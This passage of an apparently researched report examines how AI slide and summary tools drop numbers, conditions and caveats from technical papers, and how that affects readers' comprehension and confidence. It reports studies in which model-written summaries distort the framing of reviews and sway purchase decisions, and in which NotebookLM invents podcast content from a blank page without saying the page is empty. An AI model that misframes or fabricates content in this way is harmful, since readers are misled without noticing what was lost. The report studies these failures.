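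Reviewing an outline helps users catch missing sections more than missing conditions, because an outline that lists a slide on "detection performance" looks the same whether or not the slide will mention the 150 m limit. The version in Google Slides gives users a little more control. Google says they can edit the short description of each slide in the plan, so someone who knows the paper could add the limit there, but a user who hasn't read it wouldn't know to do this.

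### Room on the slide

A template can force a model to shorten text it would otherwise keep. PPTAgent, which edits existing slides instead of designing new ones, had the lowest coverage of the five tools in the ConfArena test, even though Vats and colleagues ran it with three templates for each paper and kept the best score. This result fits the view that design is the cause, but PPTAgent is also the oldest of the five tools and plans its decks differently, so the template may not be the main reason.

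Some products have recently relaxed their templates. *Gamma revamps presentation platform to make output look more human* (Gillin, 2026) reports that earlier versions of Gamma restricted users to a limited set of design components. In Gamma 5, released in October 2026, the model can write custom code and arrange elements freely, and automatic checks look for text that spills off the slide. Gamma's low content scores in SlidesGen-Bench and PresentBench predate this change. Testing the old and new versions on the same documents could show whether a freer layout preserves more content, but the models inside Gamma have also changed, which could affect the results.

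Fixed page sizes create a similar problem. A user on Gamma's community site complained that text was cut off in documents with "extensive" text on A4 pages. Someone replied that the page had no room for the extra text and suggested choosing "detailed" instead, a setting for less text. Gamma's presentations don't have this limit by default, because their slides, which Gamma calls cards, grow to fit the text. The limit applies only when the user chooses a fixed shape such as 16:9, which most people need for a projector.

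The number of slides also matters. Gamma makes ten cards unless a developer asks for another number. At 40 words a card, a ten-card deck holds 400 words, or 2.7% of the length of the average PresentBench source, and each card would have to cover about 1,500 words of the original. An 18-slide deck would hold 4.8%. Larger cards would help, but a user who accepts the default number has much less space than the typical deck in the benchmarks.

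### Effort spent on styling

Instructions about appearance may also interfere with instructions about content. The first prompts in *AI-Generated Slides* included styling rules. The researchers found that these rules made the content worse, so they removed them and styled the slides separately afterwards. They don't report how much worse the content became or in which tools. The effect would be easy to measure by making decks from the same chapters with and without the rules and counting the examples in each.

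Separating the two tasks looks sensible in any case, and SlideLab also does this, with a layout step after the writing. A tool can spend heavily on appearance without neglecting the paper. A SlideLab deck costs about $0.58 to make, of which $0.42 goes on creating images and editing the deck, and $0.10 on planning, which includes reading the whole paper. Developers therefore have little financial reason to skip that reading.

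Developers may find it harder to divide their attention between appearance and technical content. Gamma's co-founder Jon Noronha told Gillin that users increasingly complained about sameness and an "AI smell" in presentations. Gamma 5 was largely a response to those complaints, which concern repetitive layouts and generic images, not missing numbers or conditions.

Some loss of detail is also intentional. Google's *8 ways to make the most out of Slide Decks in NotebookLM* recommends slides when dense research reports "overwhelm visual learners", and promises metaphors that the reader might otherwise miss. NotebookLM's videos in *AI-Generated Slides* used many analogies, such as comparing HTML to the blueprint of a house, but contained little code. A product built for newcomers can work as intended and still leave out detail that a lecturer or an engineer needs.

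### Settings in current products

Users can change some of these constraints themselves, although products differ in what they offer.

| Product | Length | Other settings that affect content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Notebook | Short, default or long | Detailed Deck or Presenter Slides; written prompt; optional outline review |
| Gamma, through its developer interface | 10 cards by default | Expand, condense or preserve the text; brief, medium, detailed or extensive text, with medium as the default |
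| Copilot in PowerPoint | Short (3–8 slides), medium (9–17) or long (18 or more) | Tone and presentation style |
| Gemini in Google Slides | Stated in the request | Follow-up questions; editable outline |

Some tools reserve their longest decks for paying subscribers. According to 9to5Google, the long setting in NotebookLM's mobile app is for Google AI Ultra subscribers. Gamma's free plan stops at ten cards, while its paid plans allow up to 100. A student with a free account and a 34-page paper therefore can't get an 18-slide deck from Gamma in one go, however capable its model is.

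Microsoft gives the three length ranges for Copilot, but in September 2026 its *Create a new presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* still described the length, tone and style settings as reaching early-access users first, with other subscribers to follow. Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026) also reports that Microsoft is withdrawing its separate PowerPoint agent by the end of December and having Copilot Chat create presentations directly. The Copilot that the researchers tested in late 2025 may have little in common with the one people use in 2027.

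Gamma recommends the "condense" mode for long sources, but its audience field works only in the mode that expands short text. A developer who wants to condense a paper for structural engineers has to name that audience in a separate box for additional instructions. Those instructions can't override the mode, so asking Gamma to condense a paper and keep all its text won't work.

Gamma's "preserve" mode keeps the user's exact text and lets the user mark where each card should begin. This prevents most flattening by the tool, because the software only has to lay out what the user has already decided to include. But choosing the content is the hardest part of the job, and this mode leaves it to the user. Someone who wants help with it could ask a chatbot for the text of the slides, correct it against the paper, and then paste it into Gamma in this mode.

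The makers describe these settings but give no figures for how much content each one keeps. Gamma's developer interface would make this fairly easy to test. A researcher could submit the same 50 papers at 10 and 20 cards, using both medium and detailed text at each length, and score all four sets of decks with the same quiz. If accuracy on conditions and caveats rose sharply with the longer settings, the defaults would be causing much of the loss. If the extra cards mostly filled up with background, the problem would be how the model chooses its content.

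## The view that slides and vague requests are the cause

On this view, AI tools lose technical content because of the task people give them. Slides normally support a speaker, so a good slide leaves out what the speaker will say aloud. A request like "make a deck from this paper" also doesn't identify the reader, and the safest deck for an unknown reader is one anybody can follow. A person given the same task might drop the same conditions and caveats.

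The claim about slides and the claim about requests need separate evidence. People argued about slides long before language models could make them, and much of that argument is about a single slide from 2003.

### Tufte's argument

Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his work on the display of data, made the best-known case against slides in a self-published booklet, *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003). He estimated that a typical slide holds about 40 words, or eight seconds of reading, and argued that so little room pushes authors to shorten statements until they are no longer precise. Bullet points also leave out the words that connect statements, such as "because" and "only if". And since slides appear one at a time, the audience can't easily compare a claim on one with the evidence on another.

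The limited space on slides could explain omissions and vague wording. Slides also leave out connecting words, which could explain some overgeneralisation, because a claim's conditions are often stated in an "only if" clause that is easy to cut.

### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to estimate damage they couldn't see. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what the engineers knew.

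Boeing's engineers used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier tests of the formula had used only objects of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers' largest estimate for the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as big. The board's own estimate was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as big. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had predicted too much damage in the earlier tests, and partly because the formula left out a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

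The reassuring test data therefore came from objects hundreds of times smaller than the foam. This was the most important fact for a manager to know, but the engineers' slide put it last. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", where "conservatism" meant that Crater tended to overestimate damage. Bullets and sub-bullets about the tests followed. The second-to-last line described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database", and the last line gave the volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test objects.

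Tufte pointed out that the slide's title was about the choice of test models, although a reader could easily take it as a judgment about the damage. He suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a calibration test to damage that would kill everyone on board.

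The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed Tufte's analysis and largely agreed with it. The board wrote that a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life, and it criticised NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers".

The slide is a poor example of omission, though, because it includes the crucial numbers. It holds about 120 words, three times as many as Tufte's typical slide. A model quizzed on it could correctly answer a question about the foam's size. The problems were the emphasis and the vague wording, and neither coverage nor a quiz test measures emphasis. An AI-made deck could likewise do well on both measures and still mislead a reader who looks mainly at the titles.

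The crucial fact was left out of a spoken summary that used no slides. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, and stressed how uncertain their analysis was. At 8 a.m. he summarised the 40-minute briefing for the mission's managers in three minutes, without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, where it had hit and at what angle, but didn't mention how far the foam was outside the range of Crater's tests. The official minutes of the managers' meeting omitted the debris strike.

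### Replies to Tufte

Jean-luc Doumont, an engineer who teaches technical communication, replied in 2005 that Tufte was judging slides as if they were documents. During a talk, the speaker supplies the reasoning, so a slide only has to get a point across, and using few words helps the audience listen. Doumont accepted that many slides are bad but blamed the people who make them.

The design researcher Donald Norman argued that the Columbia engineers hadn't recognised the size difference as critical when they made the slides, so PowerPoint couldn't have hidden it from them. The board's findings partly support Norman. The engineers warned about the size difference in the briefing but concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, and the board thought they didn't fully understand how much the difference undermined Crater. A clearer slide would have made the warning easier to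 see, but the engineers would probably have reached the same conclusion.

The famous slide also concerned the wrong part of the wing. It was about the tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the leading edge. For those panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that foam wouldn't break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody fully presented the assumptions behind this judgement to the managers. That omission was arguably a worse failure than anything on the slide about tiles.

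Other critics thought Tufte was applying a favourite explanation too widely. Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003) noted that Tufte's analysis of the 1986 Challenger disaster had secured his reputation, and criticised him for again blaming information design for the loss of a shuttle.

Doumont's defence works only when there is a speaker. According to Tufte, NASA staff also emailed the Columbia slides to each other as attachments. People often read AI-made decks this way too. Google lets users choose between a "Detailed Deck" and "Presenter Slides", which allows for both uses, but users have to know which kind they need.

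### Whether written reports do better

Tufte wanted engineers to replace slides with short written reports modelled on articles in *Nature* and *Science*. Some readers who commented on his *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005) doubted that this would help. Will Judge wrote that professional reports are often so long, repetitive and full of caveats that the conclusions are hard to find. Athel Cornish-Bowden complained that *Nature* and *Science* let authors leave out experimental details because space is short. If Cornish-Bowden was right, a tight length limit can cause omissions in any format. Tufte replied that moving from slides to concise reports would still be an enormous improvement, and that NASA's engineers should at least write complete sentences.

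Tufte's own later example suggests that the format matters less than the author's idea of the audience. *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* reviews a 33-slide NASA deck from 2006 about the shuttle's fuel tank. Tufte found that the main slides had a "persistent habit of dequantification" and generally lacked units of measurement, while the backup slides had more numbers and were more sophisticated. Both sets were in PowerPoint, so the software allowed numbers, and someone had probably decided that the main audience didn't need them.

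### Full-sentence titles and visual evidence

Experiments on slide design also show that authors have a choice in how they design a slide. The assertion-evidence design replaces the usual topic title with a full-sentence claim and the bullets with visual evidence for it. In the leak-detection example from the first section, "Smarter leak detection with acoustic monitoring" is a topic, while "Noise alarm found 81% of leaks in cast-iron mains" is close to a full claim. A title like the second is harder to write without looking up the result.

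Michael Alley and colleagues tested the design in 2005 on geoscience students, who attended lectures with either full-sentence assertion-evidence slides or ordinary ones made of short, disconnected phrases. Students taught with the assertion-evidence slides did significantly better on multiple-choice exam questions. They also preferred those slides by seven to one. Joanna Garner and Alley later found better comprehension among engineering students who were shown assertion-evidence slides.

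These results are evidence against the idea that slides must be vague to work. They don't show how much of the benefit came from the sentences, because the visuals changed at the same time. The classroom comparison was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may also have affected the scores.

A full-sentence title isn't enough to prevent flattening. "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" is a full sentence, but it misled people. The title also has to state the right claim, which depends on how well the author or the model judges what matters. SlideLab's planner already writes a one-sentence takeaway for each slide, but its makers didn't test that feature separately.

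### Naming the audience

The claim about requests is easier to test, since a researcher can change the request and keep everything else the same. *Presentations by the Humans and For the Humans* (Mondal, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) tested it this way with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Two people with machine learning experience made four decks for each of 75 language-processing papers: a long and a short one for experts, and the same for business people.

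The Persona-Aware-D2S system plans an outline for the chosen audience, picks sentences from the paper for each slide, and then summarises them. The basic request for picking sentences described the task only as "creating a slide deck for presenting to people". The expert version described an audience that wanted "technical details, proofs and results", while the non-expert version described people who cared mostly about the overall impact and didn't know the jargon.

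The researchers scored each request by comparing the sentences the model chose with those in the human decks. Precision is the share of the model's sentences that also appear in the human decks, and recall is the share of the human decks' sentences that the model also chose.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No audience | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Audience | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Audience and length | 0.32 | 0.42 |
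| Audience and length, after training on human decks | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Naming the audience made the model much more selective but hardly helped it find more of the right material. Suppose a human deck used 25 sentences from a paper. With the basic request, the model would pick about 92 sentences, including 11 of those 25. With the audience named, it would pick about 39, including 12 of the 25. The extra sentences came from the paper, so they weren't general background filler, but they would still leave less room for the right material when the system condensed the selection into bullets.

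This is fairly good evidence that a vague request makes a model choose less relevant material, but weak evidence that it causes omission, because recall rose by only 0.03, well within the variation between differently worded prompts. Training on human decks for 20 papers raised recall much more, which suggests that the model learned more from examples than from a description of the reader. The scores also appear to combine all four kinds of deck, so they don't show whether naming an expert audience keeps more numbers and conditions in the slides.

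Even people found it hard to write differently for the two audiences. Mondal and colleagues showed raters slides on 20 topics and asked them who each slide was for and whether it belonged to a long or short presentation.

| Slides made by | Audience identified correctly | Length identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| System trained on human decks | 67.2% | 91.2% |
| System also trained on preferences | 68.2% | 89.7% |

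When the researchers asked the raters about this, they explained that slides for both audiences contained technical passages. The problem for non-experts was too much unexplained jargon, which is almost the opposite of flattening. Asking for a simpler deck may therefore remove technical terms without adding the explanations newcomers need.

### Showing the tool an example

People often struggle to describe the deck they want. *SlideTailor* (Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users provide another paper and the deck someone made from it as an example, along with a visual template. A model compares the example paper with its deck and writes a profile of the user's apparent preferences, including the order of topics and which sections to expand, condense or leave out. The system then reorganises the new paper to match the profile, drafts the outline together with a speech for each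 slide, and fills in the template.

Following a user's preferences doesn't necessarily preserve more detail. One of the published profiles condenses the background, avoids "technical depth" there, and leaves out implementation details altogether. A tool that follows this profile well will omit the same things from the next paper.

Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 30 papers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All scores are out of 100.

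| Version | Same topics as the example | Same order | Similar structure | General content quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.8 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| No content preferences | 65.8 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| No speech drafts | 73.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 47.3 |

The example changed how the deck was organised. Without it, the three scores for matching the user's deck fell by 9 to 12 points, but the score for content quality, which covers how clearly and accurately the slides convey the new paper, fell by less than one point. The system's standing instructions may partly explain this, since they already include the line "informative and longer is usually better". The researchers also paired examples with papers at random and didn't select decks made for experts, so the test doesn't show what a user would get by supplying a deck full of figures and conditions.

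Content quality was 19 points higher with speech drafts, or roughly one point on the judge's original five-point scale. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that slides are thin because a speaker fills in the rest. If that were the main cause, the model should have put less on the slides when it had a script for the details. Perhaps writing the speech makes the model work out what each slide has to explain. However, the score is a general judgement, and clearer slides could earn a higher one without including any more of the paper's results. Running a quiz test on decks made with and without speech drafts would help separate these possibilities.

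### What a better request might achieve

PresentBench suggests that vague requests can't explain all of the lost content. Even with its long lists of required content, the best tool left some out, so a user who writes a detailed request can't assume that the tool will follow all of it.

None of these slide studies compares a simple request with one that names an expert audience and lists the details to keep. Such a test could use three requests for the same papers: "make an 18-slide deck"; the same request for specialists in the field; and a third that also asks for every main result with its number, sample size and conditions. All the decks would need the same number of slides, because a longer request might otherwise produce a longer deck. Checking whether each deck answers questions about the paper's methods and limitations would reveal more about lost content than a general quality score.

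If the third request recovered most of the missing conditions, vague requests would be a major cause, and users could do a lot to fix the problem themselves. If it added numbers but removed other findings, the limit would be space on the slides. Asking only for accuracy is less promising, since it made most models' conclusions broader in the 2025 summary tests.

### Filler and prose summaries

The slide format explains why content is left out much better than it explains filler. An author limited to 40 words should cut the obvious statements first, yet half of the bullets on the flattened leak-detection slide were filler.

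Slide conventions may be part of the cause. In the human decks that Mondal and colleagues collected, about 56% of the slide titles were generic, such as "Method" or "Results", and "Introduction" and "Motivation" were among the most common title words. The short decks averaged 4.56 slides, so one slide on motivation took up more than a fifth of an average deck. A tool that follows the same conventions will set aside space for background before checking whether the paper's results will fit.

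People also put filler on slides, so it isn't peculiar to language models. Tufte estimated that about ten slides' worth of NASA's 33-slide deck was essentially free of content, such as logos, repeated titles and empty space. But slide conventions explain an unnecessary background slide better than they explain a results slide with a bullet like "The approach achieved strong detection results".

The slide format can't explain overgeneralisation in plain summaries, which have no slides, but a vague request might. The specialists who summarised medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* knew they were writing for other doctors, while a model asked simply to summarise isn't told who the reader is. That difference may explain some of the gap between the human and model summaries.

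But in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised far more than Claude 2 when given the same simple request. A vague request may give a model room to generalise, but models differ greatly in how much they do.

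## What readers understand after a flattened deck or summary

A deck that loses technical content can still leave a reader better informed than the paper would have, because many people who receive a 34-page paper won't read it, or won't follow it if they do. The loss does harm if readers learn less than they could have, feel more certain than they should, or don't realise that something is missing. A simple summary can also teach a reader the main idea while making them overconfident about the rest.

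The experiments on these outcomes mostly used text, such as plain-language summaries, chatbot answers and study guides. *AI-Generated Slides* did test AI-made slides, but it measured how students rated them, not how much the students learned. Applying the text results to slides is therefore an inference, and it is safest for decks that people read alone, since a speaker can fill gaps and answer questions.

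### When simpler text helps

The journal *PNAS* asks authors to explain their paper's significance in a short statement for non-specialists. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) had GPT-4 write these statements from the abstracts of 800 papers. GPT-4's statements used more common words than the authors' and were easier to read. To test comprehension, Markowitz had 250 people in the United States each read statements for five papers, with either GPT-4's version or the authors' chosen at random. After each one, they answered a multiple-choice question about its overall meaning, then summarised the study in their own words without the text in front of them.

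People wrote more accurate summaries after reading GPT-4's statements than after reading the authors', with average scores of 0.92 and 0.72. The difference on the multiple-choice questions was not statistically significant. The averages for those questions, 0.61 and 0.40, appear to be log-odds, which would mean people answered about 65% correctly with GPT-4's statements and 60% with the authors'.

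This is reasonable evidence that simple wording helps people grasp the gist of a study, but much weaker evidence about technical content. Google's Gemini wrote each question so that either version could answer it, so nobody needed a detail that GPT-4 had left out. Markowitz also told GPT-4 to "avoid numbers, measurements, and acronyms unless necessary", an instruction taken from the journal's guidance to authors, so both versions probably lacked most of the figures. The experiment compared these two short texts with each other, not a summary with its paper. It also used the 20 papers whose two versions differed most in their use of common words, so a typical pair might show a smaller benefit.

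Markowitz also found that people wrote in more detail after reading GPT-4's text, but measured detail by the share of adjectives. By that measure, "strong detection results" is more detailed than "81% of leaks".

How much simplification helps depends on what the reader already knows. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) gave 199 people summaries of papers that had been popular on Reddit. A science writer wrote one version for high-school students and another for college-educated adults, and extracted a third from the paper's own sentences. Readers who had never heard of the topic rated the simplest version 1.49 points easier to read than the extracts on a five-point scale, and were 1.16 points more confident that they had understood it. Readers who knew the topic well rated all three versions about the same. The study didn't test whether either group had understood the papers.

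In a later experiment with 203 people, a model had to simplify papers by explaining difficult details instead of removing them. Its simplest summaries averaged 1,005 words, about twice as long as the extracts, but readers new to the topic still benefited from them. At 40 words a slide, a summary of that length would fill 25 slides, so a deck that has to be both simple and short will almost certainly lose detail.

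*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 people without medical training six summaries of medical reviews. Experts had written three of them for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. For the other three, each participant first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract, and the chatbot then wrote a summary tailored to that conversation. People scored higher on comprehension questions after reading the personalised summaries than after reading the expert ones.

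The comparison doesn't show that the AI summaries themselves taught people more. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the later ones, and the chatbot had answered questions before people read the personalised summaries. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, the results cover only those who finished all six. Medical annotators chose questions about each study's motivation and results and excluded methodological details, so a reader could do well without knowing how a study was done.

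Chan and colleagues also found that personalisation could introduce invented facts and reinforce readers' biases. They chose expert summaries as the baseline, drawing on a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues. In that study, people understood human-written summaries better than ones written by language models but rated the two about equally. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they understood.

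### When a summary replaces the source

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) used a test that did cover details a summary might drop. The participants were 195 people aged 18 to 22 in the United States. Each read five passages in random order, taken from practice papers for the ACT, a college admission test. They read one passage without help and used a different GPT-4 tool with each of the others.

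One tool replaced the passage with a summary. Another arranged the full text under collapsible headings. The other two were chatbots shown beside the passage, one that answered questions and one that led a Socratic discussion. After each passage, participants answered the test's ten multiple-choice questions from memory. The questions were written for the full passage, so summary readers could lose marks for not knowing facts the summary left out.

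| What people read | Stronger readers | Weaker readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 82.5% | 44.9% | 68.8% |
| Summary instead of the passage | 66.5% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Passage arranged as an outline | 72.4% | 60.0% | 67.9% |
| Passage with a chatbot that answers questions | 75.1% | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Passage with a Socratic chatbot | 76.3% | 63.0% | 71.5% |

The last column combines the two groups in proportion to their sizes, 124 and 71.

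Etkin and colleagues conclude that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. But they sorted readers by their scores on the passage read without AI, and used those same scores as the baseline. Readers who were lucky on that passage would tend to score lower on the next one whatever tool they used, and unlucky readers would tend to score higher. This effect, regression to the mean, could explain much of the pattern.

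When the researchers sorted people by their college admission scores instead, the summary still lowered the stronger group's results by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35), but its benefit for weaker readers was no longer statistically significant.

The average score across all readers avoids the sorting problem because good and bad luck on the baseline passage should roughly cancel out. That average fell about six points with the summary but less than one point with the outline or the question-answering chatbot. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from losing access to the passage rather than from using AI.

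Six points is a modest loss, and people who read the whole passage still got 31% of the questions wrong. The quiz tests on slide decks compare each deck with a perfect score, but someone who read the full paper would also miss or forget some of it, probably including some of what the deck leaves out.

However, the experiment may understate what people miss when they read a summary of a long paper. When a question referred to particular lines, the website showed those lines to everyone, so summary readers saw some of the missing text. ACT passages are also far shorter than the sources people usually turn into decks.

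Other studies suggest it matters whether readers work through the source themselves. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages. The pupils took notes, used a language model, or did both, and sat a test three days later. Those who took notes, with or without the model, remembered and understood more than those who used the model alone. No pupils only read the passages, so the study can't show whether using the model was worse than reading without it.

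An AI summary may be less of a risk for someone who has already read the source. In Klopukh's (2026) master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, people read passages and then either reread them or reviewed a study guide by ChatGPT. The guides didn't raise overall test scores more than rereading did, but people enjoyed them more. This comparison is probably more relevant for a lecturer who gives students both the textbook chapter and a deck.

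*Generative AI summarization tools and deep reading comprehension among Chinese university students*, a survey of 608 undergraduates, found lower comprehension among those who used summary tools more. The link was weaker for motivated readers. A survey can't show whether summaries discourage students from connecting ideas or whether students who find reading hard are more likely to use them.

Trials of AI-written teaching material are also inconclusive. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, combines three trials of content-generating tools, with a total of 359 participants. The average gain in theoretical knowledge was 0.99 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.04 to 3.01, so the true average effect could be anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

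### Learning less from the same facts

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun doubt that a summary teaches as well as its sources, even when it includes all the important facts. They argue that people learn more when they have to find and combine information themselves, and that a summary removes that work. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) quotes their summary of seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

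In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT to look up how to plant a vegetable garden, then had to advise a friend on it. The second, with 1,979 people, is more relevant to flattening because both groups received the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Overall, summary users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and varied less from person to person.

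According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic rated advice from the language-model group as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

These results suggest that even if the missing numbers were added to a deck, its reader would still miss some of what they would get from working through the paper. The results are weaker evidence about which facts people know, because Melumad and Yun mainly measured time, self-reports and written advice. Someone can learn the same facts faster, or know plenty and still write a short answer, especially when their pay doesn't depend on its quality. Web search also involves choosing between sources, which someone reading a single paper doesn't have to do.

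*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes two other studies in which ease of use did not lead to better learning. In one, people who researched a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but engaged with the topic in less depth. In the other, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods.

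### How sure readers feel

Readers of easy science text can become more confident in their own judgement, which psychologists call the easiness effect. August and colleagues cite earlier research showing that simplified summaries can unintentionally make people overconfident about how much they understand. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, since a clearer text may have taught the reader more. It becomes a problem when confidence rises more than knowledge, so a study has to measure both.

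Markowitz measured both perceived and actual understanding. On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding 0.96 points higher for GPT-4's statements than for the authors' statements. The version they read explained 8.9% of the variation in these ratings, 2.8% of the variation in the accuracy of their written summaries, and 0.2% of the variation in their multiple-choice answers. Simple wording may therefore have affected perceived understanding more than actual understanding. But a single multiple-choice question is a noisy measure of knowledge, and that noise would lower its percentage even if the real effects were equal.

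Readers can find a simplified text clear and still misunderstand it. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 people judged simplified ChatGPT answers to questions about prostate cancer. At least 89.5% rated each of the nine answers clear. In a check of understanding, 87.4% correctly understood one of the answers, but only 63.0% understood another. At least 26% of the participants must therefore have rated the second answer clear but misunderstood it.

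The gap shows that asking readers whether a deck was clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it. It isn't evidence that simplification caused the misunderstanding, because these people weren't given the original, more difficult answers.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revising scientific abstracts felt more confident in their edits when the text seemed readable. They were also more confident when editing AI-written text, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for readability. A user correcting a fluent AI-made deck might feel similarly confident and stop checking too soon.

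Testing readers seems to reduce their overconfidence. Klopukh's participants were less overconfident after using a study guide with blanks to fill in, but not after using an ordinary one. Without this kind of feedback, readers can misjudge what helps them learn. Most of Kreijkes and colleagues' pupils preferred the language model to note-taking and considered it more helpful, although they learned less from it. A deck could include a few questions about the source's numbers and conditions. These would have to be written from the source, because questions written from the deck would only test what was on the slides.

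### How broadly readers take a claim

A slide can also make readers too sure of a finding by leaving out whom or what it applies to. *Generics in science communication* tested how people interpret such findings. The participants were 192 laypeople without postgraduate degrees and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They rated how broadly 18 one-sentence findings applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each finding had a generic version, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests".

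Laypeople thought the generic claims applied more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Across all three wordings, laypeople's ratings were 0.32 points higher than psychologists' and 0.48 points higher than biomedical researchers'. Experts from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, so experience in the field seems to matter more than a postgraduate degree. An engineer reading a medical deck may be as likely as a layperson to take a claim too broadly.

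The wording made a similar difference. Across all groups, people rated past-tense claims 0.36 points narrower than generic ones, and hedged claims 0.30 points narrower. But the past tense changed laypeople's ratings less than those of psychologists and biomedical researchers, so changing "detect" back to "detected" on the flattened leak-detection slide would help a general audience only a little. Naming cast-iron pipe would probably help more, because readers would know what kind of pipe the claim covers, although the researchers didn't test versions that named the population.

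More precise wording didn't always make a finding less convincing. People rated past-tense claims slightly more credible than generic ones, by 0.05 points, and hedged claims less credible, by 0.14 points. When asked how best to report a typical significant result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of its answers.

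ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also rated the findings as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. A model used to check slides for overgeneralisation may therefore accept a claim that a specialist would question. These differences are small, though, and people may read single sentences in a survey differently from bullets in a deck full of context.

### What readers decide

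Flattening could also lead people to make different decisions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested how far model-written text shifts the framing of its source. Across all models tested, the output changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases and gave more prominence to material from the beginning of the source in 10.12%. That emphasis on early material could cause a caveat near the end of a paper to be lost.

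The researchers then recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The university and the researchers both describe summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means they were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

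That is a large effect, but the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as negative reviews that became positive summaries. The experiment shows that a distorted summary can change what people intend to do, but not how often ordinary summaries have this effect. Most of the models were small, and the most familiar one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now several generations old.

The results may not apply well to technical decisions. Someone choosing a headset may rely on one review, but a water company would probably question the supplier or run a trial before buying hundreds of acoustic loggers. A flattened deck seems more likely to affect an early decision, such as which of five methods to investigate further, when nobody has time to read every source.

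A summary can influence readers even when the original material is still available. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) added AI summaries to mock search results. The summaries contained only information from the headlines and snippets that people without a summary also saw, and reading times didn't differ significantly between the groups. The summaries still affected people's attitudes, so what a summary emphasizes can matter as well as what it omits. If readers see a misleading deck first, attaching the paper may not be enough to correct their impression.

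### Whether readers notice what is missing

A reader who sees only the deck has to infer that something is missing, and fluent output gives few clues. Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, tested an extreme case by giving NotebookLM a PDF of a single blank page and generating 20 podcasts from it. The podcasts did not convey that the document was empty, and the AI hosts talked about puzzles, conspiracies and art instead.

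Rettberg found a subtler example in a podcast about papers from a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen in Norway. The podcast left out the role of public funding and brought in a budget model from American universities, which depend on student tuition. A listener who didn't know how Norwegian universities work would have little reason to suspect either change. Rettberg didn't test any listeners, so the examples show how hard a loss can be to notice but not how many people would miss it.

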